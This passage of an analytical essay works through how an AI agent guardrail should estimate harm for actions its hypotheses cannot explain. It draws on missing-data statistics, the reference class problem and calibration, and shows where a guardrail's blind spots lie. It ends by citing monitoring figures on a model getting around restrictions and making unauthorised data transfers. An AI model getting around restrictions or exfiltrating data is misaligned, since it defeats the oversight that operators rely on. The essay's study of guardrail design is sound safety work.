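With the same h and r at 60%, the total for the data transfer is 0.4 × 0.2% + 0.6 × 0.3% = 0.26%, so the guardrail allows it too. It would do so at any residual weight, because the total is a weighted average of 0.2% and 0.3% and can't exceed 0.3%. Whenever the base rate is below the threshold, the catch-all can't cause a block by itself, so the fact that an action is mostly unexplained has almost no effect on the guardrail's decision. I think this is the most serious practical objection to using the average without adjustment. Whether the result is a mistake depends on whether unexplained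 actions are as safe as the rest.

### The resemblance premise

The assumption that they are is the resemblance premise. Stated exactly, it is that within the class C

P(harm | unexplained) = P(harm | explained)

If the two rates are equal, both are equal to b, and the average for the class is also right for its unexplained cases.

The premise uses unexplained cases as a stand-in for cases in which the catch-all is true, but these aren't always the same. Reviewers can use a log to identify actions that all the represented hypotheses fitted badly, but they usually can't identify actions whose true explanation was missing from the list, because a wrong explanation sometimes fits well. The stand-in is closest when r is high, which is also when h matters most.

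How far wrong the premise is depends on two rates: how often harmful actions go unexplained, and how often harmless ones do. Bayes's theorem gives

odds of harm if unexplained = base odds × P(unexplained | harmful) / P(unexplained | harmless)

where the base odds are b/(1 − b). If harmful and harmless actions go unexplained equally often, the ratio is 1 and the premise is true.

A base rate of 0.3% corresponds to odds of about 0.00301. If 40% of harmful actions go unexplained and only 4% of harmless ones do, the ratio of those two rates is 10, so the odds rise to 0.0301 and the harm rate among unexplained cases is about 2.9%. If instead only 2% of harmful actions go unexplained, perhaps because most harm comes from familiar blunders, the ratio is one half and the harm rate is about 0.15%. The average can therefore be too low or too high for unexplained cases. The table shows how this affects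 the two requests, with 4% of harmless actions unexplained throughout.

| Harmful actions that go unexplained | h | Total for the backup deletion (r = 4%) | Total for the data transfer (r = 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.15% | 0.198% | 0.17% |
| 4% (premise true) | 0.30% | 0.204% | 0.26% |
| 40% | 2.9% | 0.309% | 1.83% |
| 100% | 7.0% | 0.472% | 4.28% |

The last row gives the highest possible value of h. Even if the guardrail had failed to explain every harmful action in the record, unexplained harmless actions would still outnumber them by about 13 to 1, which keeps h at 7%. With these rates, no error in the resemblance premise, however large, would change the decision on the backups. For the data transfer, the guardrail should block once harmful actions go unexplained about five times as often as harmless ones, which seems like a low threshold.

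The same arithmetic appears in statistics when people drop out of a study. Van Buuren's *Nonignorable missing data* gives an example in which 12.2% of all blood pressure readings are missing, but 35% of readings of 100 are missing. Readings of 100 make up 5.8% of the missing values but only 1.5% of the recorded ones. Filling the gaps using the recorded frequencies would add only about a quarter as many readings of 100 as there should be.

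### Missing at random, and exchangeable

The resemblance premise is a version of an assumption in Rubin's (1976) *Inference and Missing Data*. Rubin asked when a researcher may ignore the process that made some data go missing. His central condition is that the data are "missing at random", meaning that the chance of a value being missing may depend on what the researcher has observed but not, beyond that, on the missing values themselves. For example, sicker patients may skip a blood test more often, as long as earlier records show how sick they were and the result they would have received has no further effect on whether they skip it.

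For a guardrail, a case counts as observed if a represented hypothesis explains it and as missing if none does. The class C is defined by everything the guardrail has observed about the action. Harm is missing at random if harmful and harmless actions in C are equally likely to go unexplained, which means the ratio in the odds formula is 1.

This can also be put in terms of exchangeability, an idea from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, call a set of units exchangeable in some quantity if your joint probabilities for that quantity stay the same however you shuffle the units. A new unit is exchangeable with the set if this still holds once you add it. If it does and the set is large, your probability for the new unit should be the frequency in the set. This justifies the step from b to h, provided that the unexplained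 action is exchangeable in harm with the logged actions.

Lindley and Novick stress that inference is about passing from data to a new case, and that statisticians tend to concentrate on the data and neglect the connection. In one of their examples, doctors have classified 100 patients by whether they have a disease and whether they tested positive, and 40% of those who tested positive have the disease. A new patient who tests positive also has a 40% chance of having it if you judge her exchangeable with the 100 in both respects. If she comes from a town where the disease is much rarer, and you think only that the test works the same way on her, you can still use the test's error rates from the table, but the 40% no longer applies. The table is the same in both cases, so you can't use it to decide which judgement to make.

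Rougier prefers to think of exchangeability as a choice. Someone who treats a population as exchangeable chooses to ignore everything about it except the values in the sample. That is often convenient and sometimes fair. But a guardrail that treats h this way ignores the residual weight, which was the reason it needed h.

### What remains without the premise

The economist Charles Manski has long studied what can be concluded from incomplete data without assuming that the data are missing at random. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) starts from the law of total probability. The overall rate of an outcome is the rate among observed cases times their share, plus the rate among missing cases times theirs. Everything in this sum is known from the data except the rate among missing cases, which could be anything from 0 to 1. So the overall rate is at least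 the first term and at most the first term plus the share of cases that are missing.

For the backup deletion, the missing share is the residual weight, r. The bounds are 0.192% and 4.192%, so the interval is exactly r wide. Open-minded Bayesianism gives the same bounds.

The interval doesn't narrow as the record grows. If nobody ever finds out what happened in 2% of cases, the harm rate of a class remains uncertain by two percentage points whether the log holds 50,000 actions or 5 million, because each new batch also includes unknown outcomes. Manski concludes that only better data, not more data, can reduce this kind of uncertainty.

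Many researchers find intervals like this useless. Manski reports that the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954, later thought the resulting figures were too large to be useful. A guardrail seems to be in a worse position than a survey researcher, because it has to allow or block the deletion and the threshold lies inside the interval.

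Manski replies that we can decide without pretending to know the answer. The rule he favours, minimax regret, picks the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose the 1% threshold means that blocking an action is one-hundredth as bad as a harm. Allowing the deletion falls short by 3.192 points if the true probability is 4.192%, while blocking it falls short by 0.808 points if the true probability is 0.192%, so the guardrail should block. With only these two options, the rule blocks whenever the midpoint of the interval is above the threshold, which is the same as setting h to 50%. If the represented hypotheses look as safe as they do here, it would block every action with a residual weight above about 1.6%. This policy is coherent, but I doubt many companies would keep such a guardrail switched on.

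We can narrow the interval by assuming something weaker than resemblance. Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Suppose we are willing to defend only the claim that harmful actions go unexplained at least as often as harmless ones, and at most ten times as often. If the base rate of harm is 0.3% and 4% of harmless actions go unexplained, h lies between 0.3% and 2.9%. The total for the backup deletion then lies between 0.204% and 0.309%, so the guardrail can allow it without narrowing h further. For the data transfer, the range is 0.26% to 1.83%, which still includes the threshold. The weaker assumption therefore leaves that decision open, which seems about right to me because it is the harder case.

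Comparing groups can also narrow the range. In an example of Manski's, the data on three doctors put their patients' survival probability at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If we can credibly assume that all three groups have the same survival probability, it must lie in all three intervals, which means between 50% and 60%. The company could do this with several departments that lost track of different shares of their outcomes, but it would have to defend the assumption that they have the same underlying harm rate.

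### Why the log cannot test the premise, and what could

Comparing how well two models fit the log, one that assumes resemblance and one that doesn't, can't in general settle whether the assumption holds. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) prove this in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. They take any model in which the missing values influence what goes missing, and fit it to the data. They keep everything it implies about the observed values and about which values are missing, and replace only its predictions for the missing values with the ones that missing at random would require. The new model fits the observed data exactly as well, because the two models differ only about values that nobody has seen.

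For a guardrail, one model might set the harm rate of unexplained cases at 0.3% and another at 30%. If nobody recorded how those cases turned out, both models fit the log equally well. The National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) says that inference from incomplete data depends on subjective assumptions that the data can't test, and that users of common methods don't always realize they are making them.

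If the log did include those outcomes, we could compare the two rates. But an action that a guardrail blocks never happens, so its outcome never enters the log. This is the problem of selective labels, which De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) describe in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Past decisions hide the true outcomes of some cases. Courts, for instance, learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge released them. The usual statistical corrections give more weight to the observed cases that resemble the unobserved ones. They often fail here, because if a guardrail has always blocked some kind of action, there are no observed cases of that kind to reweight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the decision-maker may have acted on information that was never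 recorded. For example, a human reviewer might overrule the guardrail because of a phone call.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases where experts consistently agree. If every reviewer would refuse a certain kind of request, the company could record such requests as harmful without running them. This fills in the missing data with opinions about harm, and the reviewers may share the guardrail's blind spots.

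A direct test is to investigate a random sample of the unexplained cases. The company would restore the deleted folders or trace the transferred data, and record whether there was any harm. If the guardrail had blocked an action, the company could run it in an isolated copy of its systems. According to Manski, an ideal randomised experiment is perhaps the only setting in which researchers agree that the missing-at-random assumption is highly credible, and sampling the unexplained cases at random has the same advantage. If reviewers picked the cases that looked interesting, the harm rate in those cases might again differ from the rate in the rest.

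Suppose the company follows up 200 unexplained cases and finds no harm. By the rule of three, the harm rate among such cases is then at most about 1.5%, just under the break-even value for an action with a residual weight of 60%. This result also makes the 2.9% from the earlier example very hard to believe, since at that rate 200 cases would contain about six harms on average, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1%. Distinguishing a rate of 0.3% from one of 0.15% would take thousands of cases, but the company doesn't need that precision when the threshold is 1%.

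The follow-up has to be nearly complete, though. If the reviewers can't work out what happened in 10 of the 200 cases, Manski's bounds apply to those 10, and the harm rate in the sample could be from 0% to 5%. The cases the reviewers can't resolve are also likely to be the ones the guardrail was least able to interpret.

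## The reference class problem and the proposed solutions

If the company follows up a sample of unexplained cases, it learns the harm rate of the class it sampled from, but someone has to choose that class. The backup deletion belongs to many classes, and each may have a different harm rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

The logician John Venn, whose *The Logic of Chance* first appeared in 1866, pointed out that any single thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. In his example, nine out of ten Englishmen are worse off for living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption are better off for it. Both figures can be true, but they support opposite decisions for a doctor considering whether to send John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, to Madeira.

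The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the problem its standard modern form in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). He defined a probability as a frequency, and only a class of events has a frequency. Anyone who wants a probability for a single event must therefore first put it in a class, and the probability depends on which class they choose.

In a well-known legal puzzle, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo that many spectators had entered without paying. In Bolinger's 2020 variant, one of the spectators is Alfred, a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. Of all the people at the rodeo, 99% did not pay, but the figure is 10% among the former Boy Scouts there and 33% among the Canadians. The estimated probability that Alfred did not pay could therefore be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on which of these groups is used as the reference class.

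It would help to know how many Canadian former Boy Scouts paid, but Alfred is the only one. Averaging the two smaller groups gives about 22%. If we assume instead that being a Scout and being Canadian are independent among those who paid, and also among those who didn't, the rules of probability let us multiply the odds:

odds of not paying = 99 × (1/9 ÷ 99) × (1/2 ÷ 99) = 1/1,782

That is a probability of about 0.06%, far below all three original figures. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether the independence assumption is true.

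Sometimes the raw counts do better. The computer scientist Aaron Roth and the philosopher Alexander Tolbert (2025) retell the story with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the ten Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. But nine and two make eleven, so somebody must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. He paid. (This seems to be an accident of the numbers, since they present the case as an open one. If 11 people had paid, it would be.)

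### Other theories of probability have the problem too

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of every major theory of probability have a reference class problem, not just Reichenbach's definition. If he is right, a Bayesian guardrail can't avoid the problem just by using degrees of belief.

The classical theory divides the number of favourable possibilities by the number of equally possible ones, so the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The chance that the folder contains a unique file is one half if the possibilities are that it does or doesn't, but two thirds if they are that it contains none, one or several. On the logical theory, a probability is the support that a body of evidence gives to a hypothesis, so it changes with the evidence we include. On the propensity theory, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. The same event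 can be described as "an agent deletes a folder", for which the tendency to cause harm may be weak, or as "an agent deletes a folder on a server whose nightly copying has failed", for which it may be strong.

Subjectivists treat probability as a person's degree of belief. Many of them add that beliefs should match known frequencies, which requires knowing which frequency to match. A more permissive subjectivist asks only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. This avoids the reference class problem, but Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory theories" because they leave it unclear why probability should guide action. A guardrail's probabilities could be consistent with h set at 0.3% or at 30%, so consistency gives us no reason to trust either number.

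Hájek separates two problems. One is the metaphysical problem of what the probability that this deletion does harm is. He thinks the question is incomplete, like asking how far away Paris is without saying from where. The probability of harm given that the action is a deletion and the probability of harm given that it removes old backups are different quantities, and they don't contradict each other. Textbooks usually define a conditional probability as a ratio of two unconditional ones, but Hájek would take conditional probability as basic.

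The other, epistemological problem is which of these conditional probabilities we should act on. Hájek concedes that this problem remains, and it is the one that matters for h. The company's log contains plenty of frequencies, but none is conditional on the catch-all hypothesis.

### A prison sentence based on other people's trips

Courts have had to face the reference class problem in criminal sentencing. In December 1991 customs officers at New York's Kennedy Airport stopped Charles Shonubi, who had flown in from Lagos by way of Amsterdam. Over two days he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. His passport and his employer's records indicated that he had made eight smuggling trips, including this one. The federal sentencing rules required the judge to count the heroin from all eight, although nobody had seen or weighed what he carried on the other seven.

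The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to get 3,419.2 grams, and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months in prison. The appeals court sent the case back because it wanted "specific evidence" of the quantity. The government then produced records of 117 other Nigerian heroin swallowers whom officers had caught at the same airport in the same period, carrying 432.1 grams on average (Weinstein, 1995, *United States v. Shonubi*). Its statistician had a computer pick seven of the 117 loads at random and add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. From his analysis, he estimated a 99% probability that Shonubi had imported more than 2,090.2 grams.

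The defence replied that smugglers may carry more as they gain practice, so early trips would be lighter than the average. It also argued that people with heavy loads are more likely to get caught, in which case the 117 were not typical even of smugglers. The simulation treated Shonubi's seven trips as if seven unrelated people had made them, so light and heavy loads tended to cancel out. If each courier carries about the same amount every time, the spread of possible totals is √7 (about 2.6) times as wide, and the 99% figure is too high.

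Even a perfect simulation would measure only the variation within the chosen class. Colyvan, Regan and Ferson made Shonubi's case a standard example of the reference class problem in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001). Shonubi also belonged to other classes. He worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and toll collectors presumably import almost no heroin. The arithmetic works equally well for both groups, and nobody would sentence him on the statistics for toll collectors only because of what we know about smuggling.

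A panel of experts Weinstein had appointed agreed with the defence that figures about other smugglers could not prove the quantity by themselves. They thought these figures and the other evidence together would support at least 1,000 grams. Weinstein found that Shonubi had imported between 1,000 and 3,000 grams, and the sentence stayed at 151 months.

The appeals court threw out the sentence again. Chief Judge Newman wrote in *United States v. Shonubi* (1997) that the court had asked for evidence of Shonubi's own conduct, but the records covered 117 other people. Weinstein had argued that the figure of 427.4 grams was itself an extrapolation, because a chemist had tested only four of the 103 balloons and multiplied the result. Newman answered that the defence had never objected to that estimate, that it concerned the crime for which the jury had convicted Shonubi, and that the four tested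 balloons had come from Shonubi himself.

The court ordered a sentence based on 427.4 grams, so the other seven trips counted as zero in sentencing. Criminal courts have good reason to do this, since they would rather punish too little than too much. A guardrail that followed the same rule would always set h to zero for unstated explanations, because it never has specific evidence about them.

### The narrowest class and the homogeneous class

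Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Much of this advice is common sense. If we know the harm rate for deleting old backups, we should prefer it to the rate for deletions in general.

But narrow classes have few members. Suppose the company's log contains 10,000 deletions, 30 of them harmful, and only 20 of the deletions removed old backups, all without harm. If 20 cases are enough for reliable statistics, h is zero by simple counting and 4.5% by Laplace's rule. If they aren't, we go back to the broad class and h is 0.3%. The advice sets no minimum number of cases, and the narrowest class of all contains only the action we are asking about.

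It also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither is narrower, as in the cases of Alfred and John Smith. The usual view, following Reichenbach, is that we can't draw a conclusion in such cases until we have data on the overlap. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (Thorn 2019) argues that an informative conclusion is often possible even without that data. Alfred's case shows why such a method might be useful and why it needs care, since averaging gave 22% and multiplying odds gave 0.06%.

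Wesley Salmon proposed using the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous if no relevant way of dividing it would change the frequency. Suppose deletions on Tuesdays have the same harm rate as other deletions. Then there is no reason to separate them. But if deletions of old backups have a different rate, the class of all deletions is not homogeneous and we should split it. With this criterion, we know when to stop narrowing the class, which Reichenbach's advice leaves open.

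However, a company can't establish that a class is homogeneous from a log of ordinary length. Suppose deletions of old backups cause harm 5% of the time, about 17 times the general rate. There would still be a 36% chance that twenty of them were all harmless (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). In that case, the log would look just as it does now, and the class of all deletions would look homogeneous.

If a class of past actions is homogeneous, the harm rate is the same for actions the guardrail could explain and for those it couldn't. This is the resemblance premise. So anyone who justifies using the class average for h by calling the class homogeneous has assumed what is in dispute.

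People act on classes that they know to be mixed. In 2011, British guidance on high blood pressure recommended one kind of drug first for most patients under 55, and another for older patients and for black patients of African or Caribbean family origin of any age. Patients within each group respond differently, but the categories are useful because doctors can observe them easily and the average response differs enough between groups to matter.

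### Choosing a class by how well it predicts

In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, the legal scholar Edward Cheng (2009) proposed using statistical methods of model selection to choose reference classes systematically. Choosing a reference class is much like choosing which variables to put in a regression. A regression with too few variables misses real differences, and one with too many fits chance patterns in the data. Statisticians have formal criteria for balancing these two errors, and perhaps a court could use them to choose between rival classes.

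The best-known is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. For each model it computes

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data and L is the highest probability the model can give to the data. Lower scores are better. Adding a quantity therefore pays only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

For the company's 10,000 deletions, the broad model has a single harm rate of 0.3%, while the split model has one rate for the 20 old backups and another for everything else. None of the 20 deletions caused harm, but a rate of 0.3% already made that very likely. Splitting therefore raises ln L by only about 0.06, so AIC favours the broad class.

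Now suppose that one of the 30 harms was among those 20 deletions. Splitting raises ln L by about 1.9, so AIC favours the split, and that single event raises the estimate for old backups from 0.3% to 5%. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalises each extra quantity more than AIC does when the record is long. Here ln L would have to rise by about 4.6 to justify the split, so BIC keeps the broad class and the estimate stays at 0.3%, lower than the AIC estimate by a factor of about 17.

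Cheng's method suits a courtroom, where each side can propose a class and the judge has to choose one. It works less well for a guardrail, because the criterion can compare only the classes that someone has proposed. It also scores a model over the whole record, so 20 cases out of 10,000 have little effect on the score, and the unexplained actions may well be among those 20.

### Partial pooling

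Each of these methods picks a single class and ignores the others. Partial pooling uses a narrow class and a broad one together, with more weight on the narrow class the more cases it has. If the narrow class has k harms in n cases, and the broad rate b counts for as much as m extra cases, the estimate is

h = (k + m × b) / (n + m)

For the old backups, k is 0 and n is 20. If the broad rate of 0.3% counts as 50 cases, then

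h = (0 + 50 × 0.003) / (20 + 50) = 0.15 / 70 ≈ 0.21%

The estimate is a little below the broad rate, which seems reasonable after 20 harmless cases. If one of the 20 had caused harm, the estimate would be 1.15 / 70, or about 1.6%. It changes gradually, without the jumps that AIC produces or the pull towards 50% in Laplace's rule.

| Method | 0 harms in 20 | 1 harm in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow class, simple counting | 0% | 5% |
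| Narrow class, Laplace's rule | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Broad class | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| Class favoured by AIC | 0.30% | 5% |
| Class favoured by BIC | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| Partial pooling, broad rate counted as 50 cases | 0.21% | 1.6% |

For the ordinary backup deletion, with r at 4%, the choice of estimate hardly matters. Even with h at 9.1%, the total is 0.56%, well below the threshold. The choice would matter for a deletion of old backups that the guardrail can barely explain, with r at 60%, because the break-even value of h is then about 1.5%. With one harm in 20, the broad class allows the deletion, partial pooling narrowly blocks it, and Laplace's rule blocks it by a wide margin.

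The weight of 50 expresses how much harm rates differ between narrow classes, so it needn't be arbitrary. In the usual version of the model, it means that these rates have a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points around 0.3%. A company with many narrow classes in its log could estimate this variation. If the classes hardly differ, the weight should be larger and every estimate should be close to the broad rate.

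The main objection is that somebody still has to choose the broad class. Suppose the company pools towards the harm rate for deletions by all agents in its industry, which is 3%. The same 20 harmless cases then give 1.5 / 70, or 2.1%, ten times the earlier figure. Changing the weight has a smaller effect: with b at 0.3%, a weight of 500 gives 0.29%. Pooling also pulls the estimate for every small class towards the average, including the rare class that is dangerous but by chance has caused little harm so far. This improves the estimates overall, but those exceptions are the most important cases for a safety system.

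### When two models disagree

Roth and Tolbert accept that a single prediction may have no uniquely right reference class, but they study systems that make thousands of predictions, such as a hospital's model of which patients will need readmission. If two such models fit the data equally well but disagree about many patients, the hospital seems to have no good reason for choosing one. Roth and Tolbert prove that the hospital can always resolve this situation quickly if it can collect enough data.

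Their argument starts from a test that we can apply to any class. A model is consistent on a class, with tolerance ε, if its average prediction for the members is within ε of the share that turned out harmful. The test does not check individual predictions. If a guardrail gives an average harm probability of 2% to a class of deletions and 12% of them do harm, it fails at a tolerance of 5 percentage points. A model that passes on every class in a chosen collection is multicalibrated, a notion that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. The classes may overlap, and we can define them by the model's own output, for example as all the actions to which the guardrail gave a probability of 20%.

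We can always build such a model by repairing one that fails. We find a class on which its average prediction is off by a gap Δ, and shift every prediction in that class by Δ to close the gap. The model's squared error, which is the average of (prediction − outcome)² with an outcome of 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, then falls by Δ² times the share of all cases in that class. In the example the gap is 10 points, so if the class contains a tenth of all cases, the squared error falls by 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. Squared error can't go below zero, so the repairs must end. Each repair also makes the model more accurate, so making it consistent doesn't require giving up accuracy.

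Multicalibration limits a model's calibration error on the classes we check, but it doesn't make a given score mean the same thing for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges the common fairness argument that if a risk score is calibrated within each of two groups, a given score means the same for members of either. People belong to many groups at once, so a score of 20% might be right on average for women and for people over 60 but far off for women over 60. Testing more groups helps, but two models can pass on every listed group and still make different predictions.

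Roth and Tolbert then use the disagreement itself to define a reference class. They take the cases on which the two models differ by more than ε, assume that these make up more than a fraction ε of all cases, and divide them by which model gives the higher probability. The larger group contains at least ε/2 of all cases. Within it, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so they can't both be within ε/2 of the actual harm rate. At least one of the models therefore fails the test on this class.

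Suppose two guardrails disagree about 800 of 10,000 logged actions. In 500 of these, guardrail A gives the higher probability of harm, averaging 20% compared with guardrail B's 10%. The company counts 60 harms among the 500, or 12%. Guardrail A was therefore 8 points too high on average and guardrail B 2 points too low, so the company lowers A's predictions for those cases by 8 points. It then compares the guardrails again and repeats the process until the remaining disagreement is small.

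Each repair affects at least ε/2 of the cases and closes a gap of more than ε/2, so it lowers the squared error by an amount proportional to ε³. This limits the number of rounds to something like E/ε³, where E is the squared error at the start. Roth and Tolbert give figures for E = 0.1, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence:

rounds: 0.1 / 0.05³ = 800

samples: √0.1 × ln(20) / 0.05³·⁵ ≈ 34,000

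Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they are rough guides. A modern computer can do 800 rounds in seconds. A hospital chain or a large software company would consider 34,000 cases a modest number, and that number stays the same however much information the models use about each case. At the end, with 95% confidence, the models agree to within 5 points on at least 95% of cases.

This approach improves on the older proposals because nobody has to guess the right classes in advance. The models' disagreements show where to look. Two companies with very different guardrails could reconcile them by counting outcomes. Roth and Tolbert say the approach does not solve the problem for individual predictions.

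### What can hide in the last 5%

The theorem permits the two models to disagree by any amount on up to 5% of cases. That may be acceptable for readmissions, but it may make the theorem useless for h, because the unexplained actions could all be in that 5%. If 4% of harmless actions and 40% of harmful ones go unexplained, as in an earlier example, unexplained actions make up about 4.1% of the log. Guardrail A could give every one of them a harm probability of 0.3%, and guardrail B could give each 30%. If the guardrails agree elsewhere, they already satisfy the theorem's conclusion, so the procedure makes no repairs.

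A tolerance of 5 percentage points is also very loose when the threshold is 1%. Two guardrails that estimate 0.2% and 4.2% count as agreeing, although the first would allow the action and the second would block it. A tolerance of half a percentage point requires about 3,200 times as many samples, which is over 100 million. Where harms are rare, the squared error starts much lower, at perhaps 0.003, which reduces the requirement to about 19 million. Few companies have a log of that size with a known outcome for every action.

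Each repair compares predictions with known outcomes, so the company can't use actions that its guardrail blocked or whose effects nobody traced. The theorem also assumes that the sampled cases come from the same source as the cases the models will be used on.

The company could deal with the hidden 5% by putting "actions with a residual weight above 50%" on the list of classes from the start, since multicalibration allows any class that we can identify. If guardrail B predicts harm in 30% of such actions, and the company investigates 200 of them and finds no harm, B has predicted about 60 harms too many, and one repair corrects this. The effort required depends on how rare the class is.

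That would fix the average for unexplained actions but not the estimate for each one. In the earlier example of the data transfer and the empty file, the true probabilities of harm were 53% and 0.45%. If the two kinds of request were equally common, a guardrail that gave both of them 27% would be consistent on the class as a whole, but it would block every harmless file. To do better, it would need a way to tell the two kinds apart, and then they would no longer be a single class.

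### Counting past failures of imagination

Philosophers of science have tried a similar induction on the catch-all itself. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford collected cases in which scientists accepted a theory after ruling out the rivals they knew of, but had missed a serious one. He inferred that present scientists are probably in the same position. His induction gives a base rate for how often the true explanation is missing, so it bears on r more than on h, and it has the same problem of deciding what to count.

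Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, compares Stanford's argument with the older argument that our theories will turn out false because most successful past theories did. The older argument requires a count of past theories, and nobody knows how to produce one. For example, the number of theories physicists considered between 1800 and 1850 depends on when two versions count as one theory and how much attention counts as considering a theory. Stanford's argument generalises over scientists, and the number of scientists is at least a matter of fact.

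Even a population that can be counted may not give a useful base rate. Magnus accepts the argument only for theories that rest on eliminating rivals, where we have no good reason to think that the list of rivals was complete. He doubts that anybody could turn it into a general rate, such as a 90% chance that an unexamined theory will go badly because 90% of the historical cases did. The situations that force scientists to argue by elimination vary from field to field, and the obstacles to listing every serious rival vary even more. He therefore thinks it unlikely that such cases form "a homogeneous reference class", which is Salmon's standard.

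What counts as a missed alternative also changes over time. Special relativity was compatible with every observation physicists had made by 1785, since nothing they observed moved fast enough to show the difference from Newtonian mechanics. Magnus thinks it shouldn't count as a serious theory they failed to consider, because given what they knew, it would have been a merely sceptical possibility. Anyone compiling a base rate of missed explanations would have to decide each such case, and the rate would depend on those decisions.

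In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Samuel Ruhmkorff makes a more basic complaint about the domain of the induction. If people are bad at knowing when they have considered every plausible alternative, he asks, how can they know which of their inferences have this defect? We can't go by whether the list of theories looks complete, because in Stanford's own cases it looked complete to the scientists who made it. History is a poor guide as well. Stanford shows that nineteenth-century students of heredity missed important alternatives, but Ruhmkorff asks whether that should make us doubt modern genetics more than modern chemistry, given how little modern genetics resembles the science of that time.

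The choice has large consequences. Ruhmkorff argues that if a field falls under the induction, there is probably an unstated theory at least as plausible as the best stated one, so the catch-all should have at least about the same probability as that theory. Even if evidence eliminates every other stated theory, the probability of the best one can't rise above roughly one half. For a guardrail, this would mean a residual weight r of 50% or more on every action in the affected domain. The represented hypotheses for the backup deletion average 0.2%, so any h above 1.8% would then block it. Outside the domain, r could stay at 4% and the break-even value of h at 20.2%.

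One proposed solution is to generalise from how researchers worked, whatever their subject. The medical researcher John Ioannidis did this for clinical studies by identifying features associated with results that later fail, such as small samples, a lack of randomisation, and many teams searching through thousands of variables. A new study with those features deserves suspicion even if it concerns a disease that nobody has studied before. Ruhmkorff calls the approach promising for missed theories but points out that nobody has yet identified the corresponding features for them. Finding those features would be a large scientific project, and anyone who distrusts scientists' ability to think of every alternative would have to distrust its results too.

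## Which past cases to count for an unexplained AI action

A company has to estimate h from its own records. It could plausibly average over five classes: all past actions, reported incidents, actions in the same context, first occurrences of a new kind of action, and past unexplained cases whose outcome somebody later learned. Each class leaves something out, and the omissions push the estimate in different directions.

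| Class | What the company counts | What is missing | Likely error as an estimate of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past actions | Harms divided by all logged actions | Harms nobody noticed, and actions the guardrail blocked | Too low if harmful actions go unexplained more often than harmless ones |
| Reported incidents | Harms that somebody reported | Nearly all harmless actions | Far too high |
| Same context | Harms in similar tasks with the same tools and model | Enough cases to show a rare harm | Often zero; wrong in either direction after a change of model |
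| First occurrences | Harms among actions of a kind new to the log | Familiar actions with a hidden explanation | Too high for familiar actions |
| Past unexplained cases | Harms among actions that every stated explanation fitted badly | Cases nobody investigated, and cases that a wrong explanation fitted | Too high if investigators follow complaints, too low if harms surface late |

### One log, several averages

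The company's log of 10,000 actions contains 30 harms. Suppose 9,900 of the actions fall into ten common kinds, such as renaming a file or sending a calendar invitation, each with 990 actions and one harm. Each of the other 100 actions is the only one of its kind in the log, and 20 of them did harm.

The harm rate per action is 30/10,000, or 0.3%. The company could also calculate a rate for each kind of action and average those rates. Ten kinds have a rate of about 0.1%, 20 have a rate of 100% and 80 have a rate of zero, so the average over all 110 is about 18%. Among the kinds seen once, the rate is 20%. The table applies the guardrail's formula to each figure, with the represented average at 0.2% and the threshold at 1% as before.

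| Source of h | h | Total for the backup deletion (r = 4%) | Total for the data transfer (r = 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 0.3% | 0.20% | 0.26% |
| Average over kinds | 18.2% | 0.92% | 11.0% |
| Kinds seen once | 20% | 0.99% | 12.1% |
| Kinds seen once, upper 95% limit | 29.2% | 1.36% | 17.6% |

The guardrail allows the backup deletion under all three averages, but the last one, 20%, is barely below the break-even value of h, 20.2%. One more harm among the 100 rare actions would have blocked the deletion. With only 100 cases, the 20% estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval extends up to about 29%, and a guardrail that used this upper limit would block the deletion.

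"The rate per kind" can itself be defined in more than one way. If the company defines it as the share of kinds that have ever caused harm, the rate is 30 in 110, or 27%, because each common kind has caused one harm. The total is then 1.28%, so the guardrail blocks the deletion.

The average over kinds gives a kind with 990 actions the same weight as a kind with one. That would be right if an unexplained action were equally likely to come from any of the 110 kinds. The average over actions would be right if the guardrail failed to explain actions of rare and common kinds at the same rate. The right figure is probably between the two averages, but they differ by a factor of 60, so that range is too wide to be much help.

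The data transfer, by contrast, is allowed only under the rate for all actions, and every other row blocks it by a wide margin.

### All past actions, and how many there were

Anthropic has published figures that come close to a harm rate for everything a model does. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the safety document for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, lists what the company's automated monitoring found. The model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs) and made unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%, or two in a million.

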